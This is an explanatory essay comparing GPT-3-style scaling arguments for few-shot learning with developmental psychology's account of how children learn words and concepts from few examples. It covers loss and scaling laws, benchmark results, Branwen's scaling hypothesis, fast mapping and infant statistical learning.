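# Scaling Language Models to General Few-Shot Learning, and the Objection from Child Development

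## Few-shot learning in machines and in children

Few-shot learning means doing a new task after seeing only a handful of examples. People do this all the time. Someone who has watched two rounds of a card game can usually join in the third. For a long time, language software was much worse at this. A program that sorted film reviews into favourable and unfavourable typically needed thousands of labelled reviews before it worked, and a different task required thousands of new examples.

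GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, made a different approach look possible. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) argued that a large enough language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and that this ability grows with the model's size. Many developmental psychologists doubt that size is what matters. They reply that children also learn from few examples, without anything like the amount of text used to train the model. The two groups often use the same words for different things, so the terms need some care.

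### How a language model learns to predict text

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "so long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. To write text, the program picks one of the likely words, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

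Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are whole words. Words in other languages break into more tokens. For example, the twelve German words in the title of one of Einstein's papers become 27 tokens.

The model is a neural network, made up of many small arithmetic units. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine what each unit does with its input. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and the later Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion. The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's capacity, or how much it can represent and store.

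The parameters start out useless and get their values in pretraining, the first and longest phase of a model's training. Jurafsky and Martin compare pretraining to a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described in 1951. One player chooses a passage and the other guesses it piece by piece, hearing the right answer after every miss. In pretraining, the passage is an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, which nobody has to label. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. Knowledge besides grammar also improves the predictions. For example, some arithmetic helps a model continue "The square root of 4 is".

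Loss is the score, and lower is better. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and take the negative of its logarithm. The loss is the average over all N tokens of the text:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

If the phrase above continues with "all", the model's loss on that token is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is 2.53. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, but no model reaches this because people's next words are partly unpredictable. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of ten means that the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats loss and perplexity as equivalent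 measures, and prediction as equivalent to compression, since text that a model predicts well takes less space to store.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as a model gets more parameters, more training text or more computation. Loss falls smoothly, and each tenfold increase in resources cuts it by roughly the same proportion, so each further cut requires ten times the resources of the one before. The resources also have to grow together. Jurafsky and Martin cite a 2022 result by Hoffmann and colleagues that a developer with four times the computing budget should roughly double both the parameters and the training text.

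Researchers use such curves for planning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that they can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, though this leaves out later reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures OpenAI had released for 13 of its models, all scored on the same body of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. These figures are arranged by release date, and newer models can differ in data and method as well as size, so they do not amount to a scaling law.

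A scaling law predicts a model's average error on the next token, but not the point at which the model will be able to translate a sentence or follow the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle from three examples. OpenAI built GPT-3 to test the further hypothesis that few-shot ability would improve as this error fell.

### Fine-tuning and prompting

Developers have two main ways to get a pretrained model to do a particular job. The first is fine-tuning, in which the developer collects labelled examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, and trains the model further on them, changing its weights. This often works very well, but the developer needs a new dataset for every task, and the model may pick up accidental patterns in a narrow set of examples and fail on examples unlike them.

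Prompting leaves the weights alone. The user writes some text, the prompt, and the model continues it. Brown and colleagues distinguish three kinds of prompt by the number of worked examples, or "shots", in them. A small translation task shows the difference:

```
Zero-shot
    Translate English to French.
    bread =>

One-shot
    Translate English to French.
    apple => pomme
    bread =>

Few-shot
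    Translate English to French.
    apple => pomme
    house => maison
    to swim => nager
    bread =>
```

In all three cases the right continuation is "pain". The zero-shot prompt has only an instruction, the one-shot prompt adds a single example, and the few-shot prompt adds several. For GPT-3, "several" usually meant 10 to 100, the number that would fit in its context window, which is the text a model can take in at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, while current models can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens.

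One-shot prompting is a separate category because people often explain tasks to each other with a single example. Someone who hires workers online, for instance, will commonly show them one finished item. Brown and colleagues thought that one-shot prompts, and sometimes zero-shot prompts, made the fairest comparison with human performance. They also pointed out that a task can be unfairly hard with only an instruction. A person asked for a table of world records in the 200 metres might reasonably want to know what the columns should be.

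In-context learning is few-shot learning in which the examples are in the prompt, as in the last prompt above, and the model's weights do not change. The examples change only the model's input and, temporarily, the activity in its network. Once the three French examples are deleted, they have no further effect on the model. According to Jurafsky and Martin, whatever the model learned in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends.

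The same prompt shows what task-agnostic means. If we replace the French words with sums or misspelt words, the model attempts the new task with the same weights. Earlier systems were task-agnostic only in their design. Each needed fine-tuning to be useful for a given task, so in practice there was one version for translation and another for answering questions.

Brown and colleagues call the whole process meta-learning, which means learning from many tasks how to learn a new one quickly. Pretraining is the slow outer loop, in which the model encounters many kinds of pattern in its text. The inner loop takes place within one prompt. Brown and colleagues meant the term to be neutral on whether the model learns the task in the inner loop or only recognises one it already knows.

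Most people today use models that have been trained further after pretraining. A model with only pretraining continues the text it is given. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early GPT model that was prompted with "Translate to French: The small dog" and produced "The small dog crossed the road," which is a reasonable continuation but not a translation. A few examples in the prompt make the intended pattern much clearer, which is one reason they helped so much in 2020. Developers now also use instruction tuning, which fine-tunes the model on many varied instructions paired with suitable responses so that it follows instructions in general. A modern chatbot's success with a zero-shot prompt is therefore partly due to this further training, and isn't evidence of what pretraining alone can do.

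### Fast mapping

Drill can hardly explain how fast children learn words. Jurafsky and Martin estimate that a child has to learn about 7 to 10 words a day to reach the vocabulary of a typical American adult by age 20. Most of these words seem to come from reading. Children too young to read have to learn words from speech, and adults rarely define the words they use.

Carey and Bartlett (1978), in *Acquiring a Single New Word*, tested how much a three-year-old learns from one passing remark. They used "chromium" to mean olive green. First they checked which colours each of 19 nursery-school children could name, and what the child called olive. About a week later, during an ordinary activity such as setting out snacks, the child's own teacher indicated two trays and said, "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." Nobody mentioned that there was anything to learn, and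 the child could choose the right tray without paying attention to the strange word, because the other tray was red.

Seven to ten days later, a research assistant gave the children several tests. They had to name the colour olive, find "the chromium one" among nine colours, and pick out the colour words from a list that included "chromium" and the nonsense word "tearval". Ten weeks later, the children heard "chromium" from their teacher twice more and took the tests again.

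Carey and Bartlett concluded that about half the children had kept something from the single encounter. Their knowledge was patchy. One child called olive "crum". Eight of the children understood the question about which words were colours, and four of those accepted "chromium" while rejecting "tearval". When asked to pick out the colour, 47% gave an acceptable answer, but so did 35% of a control group who had never heard the word, a difference that chance could easily produce. Even after the later encounters, only one child had mastered the word completely, and eight showed no sign of having learned anything.

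Carey and Bartlett called the first, partial idea of a word's meaning a fast mapping, and the long process of completing it extended mapping. Later writers mostly remembered fast mapping. Swingley (2010), in *Fast Mapping and Slow Mapping in Children's Word Learning*, points out that fewer than one in ten of the children had linked "chromium" to olive green. In his reading, the study's real finding was that a child can open a mental entry for a new word after very few encounters and keep it for days, even if most of it is still blank. The research that followed tended to make the task easier, with more explicit teaching, little or no delay, and a choice between two objects. It also moved beyond colour. *Word learning in children* (1987) describes experiments in which two- to four-year-olds met new words for shapes and textures as well.

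Children do very well when tested immediately. *Prior Exposure and Toddlers' Sleep-Related Memory for Novel Words* describes their guesses as fast and highly accurate, but reports a drop when researchers test memory. Munro, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Why word learning is not fast*, report that children rarely retain a fast-mapped word for even five minutes. Saying that children learn a word from one example is therefore too generous, since they make a good first guess but only sometimes retain a trace of it.

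Brown and colleagues borrowed their test of new words for GPT-3 from this line of research. They gave the model definitions of invented words, such as "Gigamuru" for a Japanese musical instrument, and had it use each in a sentence, which it did plausibly. The test resembles the chromium study only fairly loosely, because GPT-3 used each word immediately, with a full definition in its prompt, while the children were given an oblique hint and tested a week later.

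### Two kinds of sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, but it is hard to decide when to start counting. One can count everything the learner has taken in since training or life began, or give an experienced learner a new task and count only the examples of that task.

A model can learn a new task from few examples and still need a vast amount of pretraining data, as GPT-3 did. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3 moved closer to human efficiency on a new task but still took in far more text during pretraining than a person meets in a lifetime. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, puts the difference between large models and children at up to five orders of magnitude. It is true both that GPT-3 learns from ten examples, much as a person would, and that it needed a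 large part of the internet first, because the first claim is about the prompt and the second is about pretraining.

Children's quick learning also rests on slower learning that came before. Carey and Bartlett mention a dissertation by Rice, also from 1978, on 11 children who did not yet know any colour words. These children needed an average of 85 trials to learn to say "red" for red objects, and 52 more for "green". Four of them still could not tell the two apart after 1,000 trials spread over several weeks. In the chromium study, by contrast, children with one or two colour words learned as well from a few casual remarks as children with nine or more. The first colour word seems to take much more training than later ones, although the two studies taught and tested in different ways.

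*Brain-constrained neural modeling explains fast mapping of words to meaning* shows the same pattern in a computer simulation. Networks modelled on regions of the human brain formed a stable link between a word and its meaning after 1 to 10 learning events if they had already been exposed to the relevant sounds and concepts. Networks without that background needed 40 to 100. The number of examples a child or a machine needs for a new task therefore depends partly on what it has already learned.

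Some of what a learner has may not come from data. An inductive bias is a tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same evidence equally well. A child who sees a kangaroo, a koala and an unfamiliar smiling marsupial, and hears "Look at the quokka", will usually assume that each thing has one name and settle on the unfamiliar animal, although nothing in the sentence rules out the koala. Some psychologists also think infants have core knowledge, a set of innate expectations about objects, agents, number and space. Frank lists such knowledge as one possible reason why children need so little language, along with the richness of what they see, hear and touch, and the way other people talk with them and adjust to them.

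The capacity thesis is that the current kind of language model, given enough parameters and correspondingly large amounts of text and computation, will learn new tasks from a few examples as generally as people do. The other-means thesis is that children learn from few examples because of what they bring to a task and how they get their experience, so making the same kind of model bigger will not lead it to learn the way they do.

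Stated like this, both theses can be partly true. Greater capacity might give a model excellent few-shot performance even if it still needs far more text than a child does. The machine would then have acquired a similar ability in a different way. Brown and colleagues allowed for something like this when they suggested that pretraining might become more efficient through experience of the physical world or improved algorithms. The theses conflict only if one side claims that size alone will also remove the need for so much data, or the other claims that no amount of size can produce general few-shot learning without the means children use.

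## The argument that scale yields general few-shot ability

In 2019 there was little reason to expect prompting to replace fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-2, released that year, could attempt a task from its prompt alone, but it answered only 4% of the questions in the Natural Questions test. On CoQA, in which a system answers a series of questions about a passage, it was more than 35 points behind the best system of 2020. Brown and colleagues suspected that the method was sound but the model was too small, so they trained the larger GPT-3 to test this.

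### From predicting text to learning from a prompt

Brown and colleagues begin from the premise that people take up new tasks easily and can even switch between them without preparation, for example when they add up a bill during a conversation. They treat this as common knowledge and report no experiment on it.

They then suppose that predicting varied text trains many skills at once. A phrase list in a travel guide repeats one small translation task dozens of times, and a page of worked sums does the same for arithmetic. A model that picks up the pattern partway down the page will predict the rest better, so training strengthens both the skill and the tendency to pick up patterns. The paper illustrates the idea with a diagram of such sequences, which, according to the caption, do not represent real training text. Nobody counted how often such passages occur or measured how much a model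 gains from them, so this part of the argument is an inference.

The claim about loss has much better support. From 2018 to early 2020 the largest models of this type grew from 100 million parameters to 17 billion, and each increase improved their writing or their test scores. Earlier work at OpenAI had found that loss follows a power law as models grow. The curve for GPT-3 and its smaller relatives was

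loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is the computation used in training, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second for a whole day. Multiplying C by ten multiplies the loss by about 0.9, which is a cut of roughly a tenth. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, and the formula puts its loss at 1.73. The new models extended the earlier trend by two orders of magnitude with only a slight departure from it.

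The argument needs another inference to get from loss to few-shot learning. In-context learning draws on skills stored in the model's parameters. A larger model can store more of them, so it should also be better at picking up a task from its prompt. Brown and colleagues called this only "plausible", and the loss curve could not confirm it. In an imagined conversation in *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline than to Eliezer’s*, a forecaster can extend the loss curve on request but has "no idea" whether good few-shot learning will appear at 0.1 billion parameters or at 100 billion. In a press statement for Brown and colleagues, Dario Amodei wrote that the capability had "emerged" from a model ten times larger than any before it.

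### Eight models of different sizes

To test the hypothesis, Brown and colleagues trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. People usually mean the largest one when they say GPT-3. All eight had essentially the same design as GPT-2, and each trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, with some books and Wikipedia. Differences in their scores therefore cannot come from the amount of text. They could come from either size or computation, because a larger model does more computation on every token and the experiment varied the two together.

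The model sizes are unevenly spaced. Each of the smaller models is at most about three times the size of the one before it, while GPT-3 is more than 13 times the size of the next largest. A sudden rise at the end of a curve may only reflect that last step. The small models were also trained on far more text for their size. The smallest had 2,400 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had fewer than two, which was too few by the rule Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022.

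The researchers then ran each model on more than two dozen tests with zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts. They drew the examples at random from each test's training set. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers.

Brown and colleagues averaged the results of 42 benchmarks that measure accuracy. As model size increased, the zero-shot average rose steadily and the few-shot average rose faster, so the gap between them widened. They offered this average as a rough picture and warned against treating it as a rigorous benchmark. The individual scores are more informative, and the table gives some of them for four of the eight model sizes, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are historical figures, and current models are far stronger.

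| Test | Prompt | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (average) | zero-shot | 40.6 | 49.6 | 54.4 | 58.2 |
| | few-shot | 50.2 | 60.0 | 66.9 | 73.2 |
| TriviaQA | zero-shot | 4.2 | 19.7 | 41.8 | 64.3 |
| | few-shot | 7.0 | 32.1 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| CoQA | zero-shot | 34.5 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 81.5 |
| | few-shot | 31.1 | 66.8 | 79.9 | 85.0 |
| Symbol removal | zero-shot | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 8.3 |
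| | few-shot | 0.1 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| Three-digit addition | zero-shot | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 34.2 |
| | few-shot | 0.2 | 0.6 | 8.4 | 80.4 |
| ANLI, round 3 | few-shot | 35.0 | 36.0 | 34.5 | 40.2 |
| WiC | few-shot | 49.8 | 53.0 | 51.1 | 55.3 |

On SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of language understanding, few-shot prompts' lead over zero-shot prompts also grew with model size, from 9.6 points in the smallest model to 15 in the largest, though not with every increase in size. On the official version of the test, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. BERT-Large, an older model from Google, scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on 125,000 examples, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0.

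TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, fits the argument less well. GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with 64. Its 64-example score beat the best fine-tuned system of the time, which could search 21 million documents for answers, while GPT-3 could use only what it had stored in pretraining. But the gain from few-shot examples over none, which had grown with model size to almost 16 points in the 13-billion-parameter model, fell to 7 in GPT-3. A quiz question needs little explanation, so a model that can already answer most of the questions may have less to gain from examples.

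CoQA is scored by F1, which measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in a correct one. GPT-3 scored 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0 with zero, one and five examples, a few points below human scores and below the fine-tuned record of 90.7. Nearly all the improvement came from model size, and the examples added only 3.5 points.

The clearest sign that large models make better use of examples comes from a task that Brown and colleagues devised. They put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and the model had to restore "succession". This is harder for a language model than it looks, because the model receives tokens and has to work out which letters they contain. GPT-3 succeeded with 8% of the words when it had no examples, 45% when it had one and 67% when it had a hundred. For the 13-billion model the same three figures were 1%,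 7% and 27%, and for the 1.3-billion model they were 0%, 1% and 4%. The researchers plotted such scores against the number of examples and called the results in-context learning curves, which get steeper as the models get larger. A plain-English description of the task also improved the scores.

On some tests, only the large models benefited from examples. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, examples in a fill-in-the-blank format lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 43% to 22% but raised GPT-3's from 76% to 86%. A single example lowered every model's accuracy, perhaps because one was too few to show the format. On 374 analogy questions from an old American college entrance exam, where the average applicant had scored 57%, examples added less than a point to the 13-billion-parameter model's score but raised GPT-3's from 54% to 65%.

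Brown and colleagues suggested from results like these that larger models might be "more proficient meta-learners". The widening gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A model that cannot add will fail at addition with or without examples, so its gap will be close to zero. As it gets better at adding, a gap can open even if the model is no better at learning from its prompt. In three-digit addition, models may have improved at both. Between the two largest models, the zero-shot score rose from 1% to 34% and the few-shot score from 8% to 80%. The symbol puzzle gives a cleaner comparison, since even GPT-3 could do little of it without examples, but a model still has to know how words are spelled before an example can help.

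Many readers thought the gains were modest for a model over a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and the blogger nostalgebraist called the work "a disappointing paper".

### Tasks on which GPT-3 failed

Greater size barely helped on some tasks. In ANLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The test uses items that earlier models got wrong. Guessing would score about 33%, and the seven models smaller than GPT-3 stayed near that level. With examples, GPT-3 scored 40.2% on the last of the test's three rounds, compared with 48.3% for the best fine-tuned system. On the first two rounds it scored 36.8% and 34.0%, compared with fine-tuned records of 73.8% and 50.7%.

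WiC asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's official score was 49.4%, no better than chance, and several rewordings of the prompt did not help. On the high-school part of RACE, a reading test from school English exams, it scored 46.8%, compared with 90% for a fine-tuned system. When asked to spell words backwards, it got fewer than one in 200 right, even after a hundred examples.

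Brown and colleagues noted that ANLI and WiC both require comparing two pieces of text. GPT-3 reads from left to right, so it processes the first sentence before it has seen the second, while some fine-tuned models could use the words on both sides of any point. If that is the cause, these failures come from the model's design, and adding parameters would be an indirect way to fix them. The researchers offered this only as a possible explanation and did not build a bidirectional model of the same size to test it.

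### Checking for memorised answers

When a model is trained on much of the web, its training text may include the test questions, and a larger model can memorise more of that text. Scores could therefore rise with size even if larger models were no better at learning from a few examples. Brown and colleagues tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

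"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" measures how overlap between the benchmarks and the training text affected GPT-3's scores. It scores GPT-3 again on a clean version of each benchmark, without any item that shares a run of 13 words with the training text. This removed more than half the items from a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores hardly changed. Many of the overlaps were harmless. In three reading tests, for example, the check flagged over 90% of the items because their passages were in the training text, though the questions and answers were not.

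Two benchmarks did look suspect, and the paper marks both results with an asterisk. On the clean versions, GPT-3 scored about 3 points lower on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, and 2.6 points lower on the Winograd schemas, which test whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The training text contained 132 of the 273 Winograd items. For arithmetic, the researchers searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. GPT-3's wrong answers also often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests it was attempting the calculation more than recalling answers.

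The dropped items might have been harder than those that remained, which would hide an effect of memorisation. Brown and his co-authors thought this unlikely, because so many of the shifts were close to zero and the small models, which can memorise little, showed similar shifts. The check is on the whole reassuring about copied answers, but it looked only for matching strings of words, so it could not detect whether the model had been trained on many other problems of the same kind.

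### The invented words

The test of invented words, which comes closest to research on children, was much smaller than the others. Brown and colleagues wrote six definitions and the first example sentence, for a small furry animal called a "whatpu". GPT-3 wrote the other five sentences. Each new prompt included the earlier words and sentences, so the model had up to five examples of the task but only one definition of each word.

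The researchers judged all five sentences correct or at least plausible. They produced them in one sitting and did not discard or repeat any. For the verb "to screeg", which meant to swing a sword at something, GPT-3 formed the past tense "screeghed", though its phrase "screeghing at each other" is slightly awkward. The researchers did not score the sentences, use an independent judge or compare GPT-3 with the seven smaller models, so the test gives no evidence about the effect of size.

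The test was also easy because each definition named a familiar category, such as a vegetable or a car, and a sentence that suits the category will usually suit the new word. GPT-3 described a Gigamuru as a gift from an uncle that the speaker loves to play at home, which could be said of almost any instrument. Children more often face the reverse problem of working out a word's meaning from a single use, which Brown and colleagues mention but did not test.

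### Reservations in the GPT-3 paper

Brown and colleagues expected that scaling up text prediction would eventually reach a limit, and thought it might already have done so. One reason was that the training objective gives every token the same weight, so a comma counts as much as the name on which a whole story depends. They also pointed out that a useful assistant has to pursue goals, which is hard to express as predicting the next word, and that a model trained on text alone lacks experience of the physical world. GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge. They thought another method would probably have to supplement prediction, and suggested learning from human judgements, reinforcement learning and training on images.

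"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also lists poor sample efficiency in pretraining as a weakness. Its experiment provides little evidence about whether increasing model size would fix this. The larger models reached a lower loss on the same 300 billion tokens, so size helped in one sense. But none of the models was trained on less text than that, let alone on the amount a child hears.

They also left open whether a prompt teaches the model anything, and thought the answer might vary by task. Brown and colleagues held that the ability to translate must come from pretraining, but that the model probably learned to unscramble words and use invented ones from the prompt. They added that it isn't clear what people learn from scratch either. Some of GPT-3's results do look like cases of recognizing a task it already knew. One example nearly doubled its score for translating Romanian into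 English, from 19.9 to 38.6 on a standard scale, and it can hardly have learned much Romanian from one sentence. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, later developed a theory in which the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share.

### The scaling hypothesis

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen (2020) draws a much bolder conclusion from the same results. He presents GPT-3 as evidence for the old idea that intelligence in general consists of simple units and simple learning rules, applied to varied experience on a very large scale. The essay is dated 28 May 2020, like the GPT-3 paper, although he has revised it since.

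Branwen distinguishes a strong and a weak form of the hypothesis. The strong form holds that researchers need only a design they can enlarge more or less uniformly. As they train bigger networks on more varied data, "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally", because such behaviour becomes the easiest way to do well on all the data at once. He compares this with biology, where in his view the human brain looks much like a scaled-up primate brain. The weak form, which he attributes to DeepMind, also requires very large models, but holds that researchers must first discover the right algorithm for each component of intelligence. He thought OpenAI was betting on the strong form.

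He also proposes a mechanism, in which a large network contains a huge number of smaller models that compete to predict the data. Those that memorise or rely on superficial cues are quick to learn, so they win early in training. But a model can't memorise every sum on the internet. A store of memorised sums grows with the data, while a general procedure for addition stays the same size, so the procedure eventually becomes the simpler solution. Branwen thinks that learning from a prompt arises in the same way, once the training text contains so many slightly different tasks that learning each one separately is impractical. In a follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he explains why this should come late. A model gains more at first from memorising facts, because the ability to reason or follow instructions improves its predictions only occasionally.

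The same thought underlies what he calls the pretraining thesis. He measures loss in bits per character rather than per token. An untrained model starts at 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common lowers this to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. The sentences a model produces start to make sense at around 2. People reach about 0.7. The intermediate figures are only illustrations, based on his experience of watching small networks train.

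The remaining errors are rare, so correcting them barely lowers the average loss. A model that always gets right whether Janelle is "he" or "she" has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character lower than a model that guesses at random. Getting right whether a character in a story is alive or dead, or whether ice cream in a freezer melts, makes even less difference. But Branwen writes that "the last bits are deepest", because once a model has learned everything easier, only such errors are left to remove, and removing them requires something like understanding.

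This is a good argument that perfect prediction would require understanding. It does not establish that training will produce that understanding, as Branwen recognises. Before GPT-3, he thought the thesis was too much like a magic trick. He worried that training might need more text than exists, that models might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason, or that abstraction might require a different design. He changed his mind after GPT-3, mainly because it learned from prompts although nobody had designed it to, and because its loss curve showed no sign of flattening. He admits that he knew of no one who had made numerical predictions of GPT-3's abilities, and that he could not say what a larger model would learn.

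He overstates how much GPT-3 reduced GPT-2's loss. He says the loss halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in base-2 logarithms and the second in natural ones. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the reduction was closer to a quarter. If anything, the correction helps his case, since it means a smaller improvement in prediction accompanied the same change in ability.

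Branwen's hypothesis goes further than the GPT-3 paper, in which Brown and colleagues reported a trend across eight models and expected it to run into limits. Branwen extends the trend to intelligence as a whole, and treats GPT-3's left-to-right processing and its training on web text as crude choices that a bigger effort would easily improve on. He offers a reason why a network should move from memorising to using general methods, which the paper does not attempt. He also claims that a network trained on enough different tasks will learn useful prior expectations from them, and so need far less data for the next one, without any special mechanism. Someone who believes that children learn quickly because of innate expectations, or because of how adults talk to them, could accept every score in the GPT-3 paper, but would have to reject this last claim or show that a network could not get from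 text what children start with.

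## The argument that children learn by other means

According to the scaling hypothesis, a network learns new tasks quickly once it has trained on enough different ones. Many developmental psychologists think that children learn quickly for other reasons, which a bigger network would not share. No single author sets out the whole argument, but its parts fit together as follows:

1. Children generalise correctly from few examples.
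2. They have no more language data than adults, and their memory and attention are less mature.
3. Specific mechanisms explain their success, such as early expectations about objects, exploration and interaction with other people.
4. Training a model to predict text lacks those mechanisms.
5. So enlarging the model does not supply them.

The first premise is fairly safe, although the chromium study showed that a child's first guess at a word is often incomplete. According to Snedeker, Brent and Gleitman (2001), even an ordinary child learns about 10,000 words in the first five years of life, or more than five a day. They call this a "poverty of the stimulus" problem, because what a child sees and hears fits many meanings besides the right one. In an example the philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave in 1960, a traveller sees a speaker of an unfamiliar language point into the distance and shout "Gavagai!"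 The word could mean an animal, its tail, the colour green or a tail on green grass.

The second premise compares children with adults to show that a more powerful mind doesn't explain success at learning language. Aslin and Saffran (2025), in *Statistical learning*, note that infants hear three or four syllables a second and have very limited working memory. Adults can hold more in mind, yet they tend to end up worse at a new language. Kuhl (2011), in *Social Mechanisms in Early Language Acquisition*, reproduces a well-known curve showing that the later people begin learning a second language, the less skilled they are in it. Some psychologists think a small memory helps, an idea they call "less is more".

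None of this is direct evidence about model size. The curve shows how well people eventually speak, not how many examples they needed. Adults already have a first language, which may interfere with the second. Working memory is more like a model's context window than its parameter count, so children's success with little of it is weak evidence about the value of extra parameters.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise. Unless psychologists can say what children do instead, the fact that they manage with an immature memory is only a puzzle. The fourth premise is the most open to attack, because it has two readings. The weaker reading, that nobody writes curiosity or an expectation that objects are solid into the rule for predicting the next token, is true. The conclusion requires the stronger reading, that a network can't acquire anything equivalent while it learns to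 predict, and Branwen's whole argument is that it can.

### Core knowledge

In one version of the argument, children start with core knowledge of objects, agents, number and space. Its best-known proponent is the Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. Supporters point to infants a few months old who look longer at a ball that seems to have passed through a solid shelf than at one that has landed on it. The infants seem to expect solid things to block each other. But they have already had months of experience, so the result alone can't show that the expectation is innate.

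Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) applied similar ideas to AI in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, four years before GPT-3. They argued that machines should build causal models of the world, which explain events as well as recognise patterns in them. They also wanted learning to rest on intuitive theories of physics and psychology, so that a machine could relate a new fact about a cup or a person to what it already knew. Finally, they wanted machines to combine compositionality, which means making new ideas out of familiar parts, with learning to learn. Brown and colleagues claimed to see learning to learn in GPT-3, so the two sides agree on this ingredient but differ over whether a network needs the others built in.

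Joshua Tenenbaum, one of Lake's co-authors, puts the contrast more sharply in MIT's *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* (2025). He says that today's AI "can start very dumb and become very smart", while people are intelligent about simple things from the start and build on them. His MIT colleague Jacob Andreas adds that whatever evolution gives an infant has very little to do with language and comes from much older problems of reasoning and learning. An MIT group built some of this knowledge into a program for a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The program worked out other agents' goals from their actions and succeeded on 98% of a series of tasks based on infant development. This shows that programmers can supply such knowledge by hand, but not that infants are born with it or that a network could not learn it.

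For a long time, the speed of language learning was itself a main reason for thinking that much of language must be innate. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, tested whether infants are better learners than this reasoning assumed. Fluent speech has no reliable pauses between words, so an infant has to find out where each word ends. One clue is the transitional probability, or how often one syllable follows another:

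probability of Y after X = frequency of XY ÷ frequency of X

In "pretty baby", for example, "ty" follows "pre" more reliably than "ba" follows "ty", because many other words can come after "pretty".

The researchers played 24 infants two minutes of synthetic speech, made of four invented three-syllable words in random order. It was a monotone with no pauses or stress, and sounded like "bidakupadotigolabubidaku". The probability of one syllable following another was 1 within a word and 0.33 across a word boundary. The infants then heard one item at a time, repeated, while the researchers timed how long each infant looked towards a blinking light beside the sound. Infants listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to the invented words and 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in a new order. The longer listening suggests that they found the new order unfamiliar.

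A second group of 24 infants had a harder test, in which some items were "part-words" that they had heard in the stream, made of the last syllable of one word and the first two of another. They listened to part-words for 7.60 seconds, compared with 6.77 for whole words. The whole words had also occurred more often, so the infants might have relied on frequency alone. *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found that infants do use transitional probabilities.

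The differences are under a second, and nothing in the experiment gave the words a meaning. Still, two minutes is very little time in which to learn. In a commentary published alongside the study, Bates and Elman took it as proof that "babies can learn". Saffran and colleagues suggested that some of what looks like innate knowledge may come from learning mechanisms with innate biases.

The result supports the other-means thesis less than one might expect. Tracking which syllable is likely to come next is close to what a language model does in pretraining, so infants and models appear to share one of the best-documented mechanisms in early language learning. Aslin and Saffran compare infants to large language models because both learn from every encounter, although a model does so only during training. They also point out that speech contains an infinite number of statistics, too many for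 any infant to check. Something must direct the infant to the useful ones, whether evolution or earlier learning, and the 1996 experiment could not determine which. Earlier learning could help because an infant who has already picked out some words can start tracking sequences of words as well as syllables.

### Exploration and causal theories

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives a larger role to exploration. She thinks young children build theories of what causes what and revise them as evidence comes in. Children also produce much of this evidence themselves. In the MIT article, the psychologist Laura Schulz says that toddlers clip clothespins to the cat or set Play-Doh traps for a velociraptor without anyone suggesting it.

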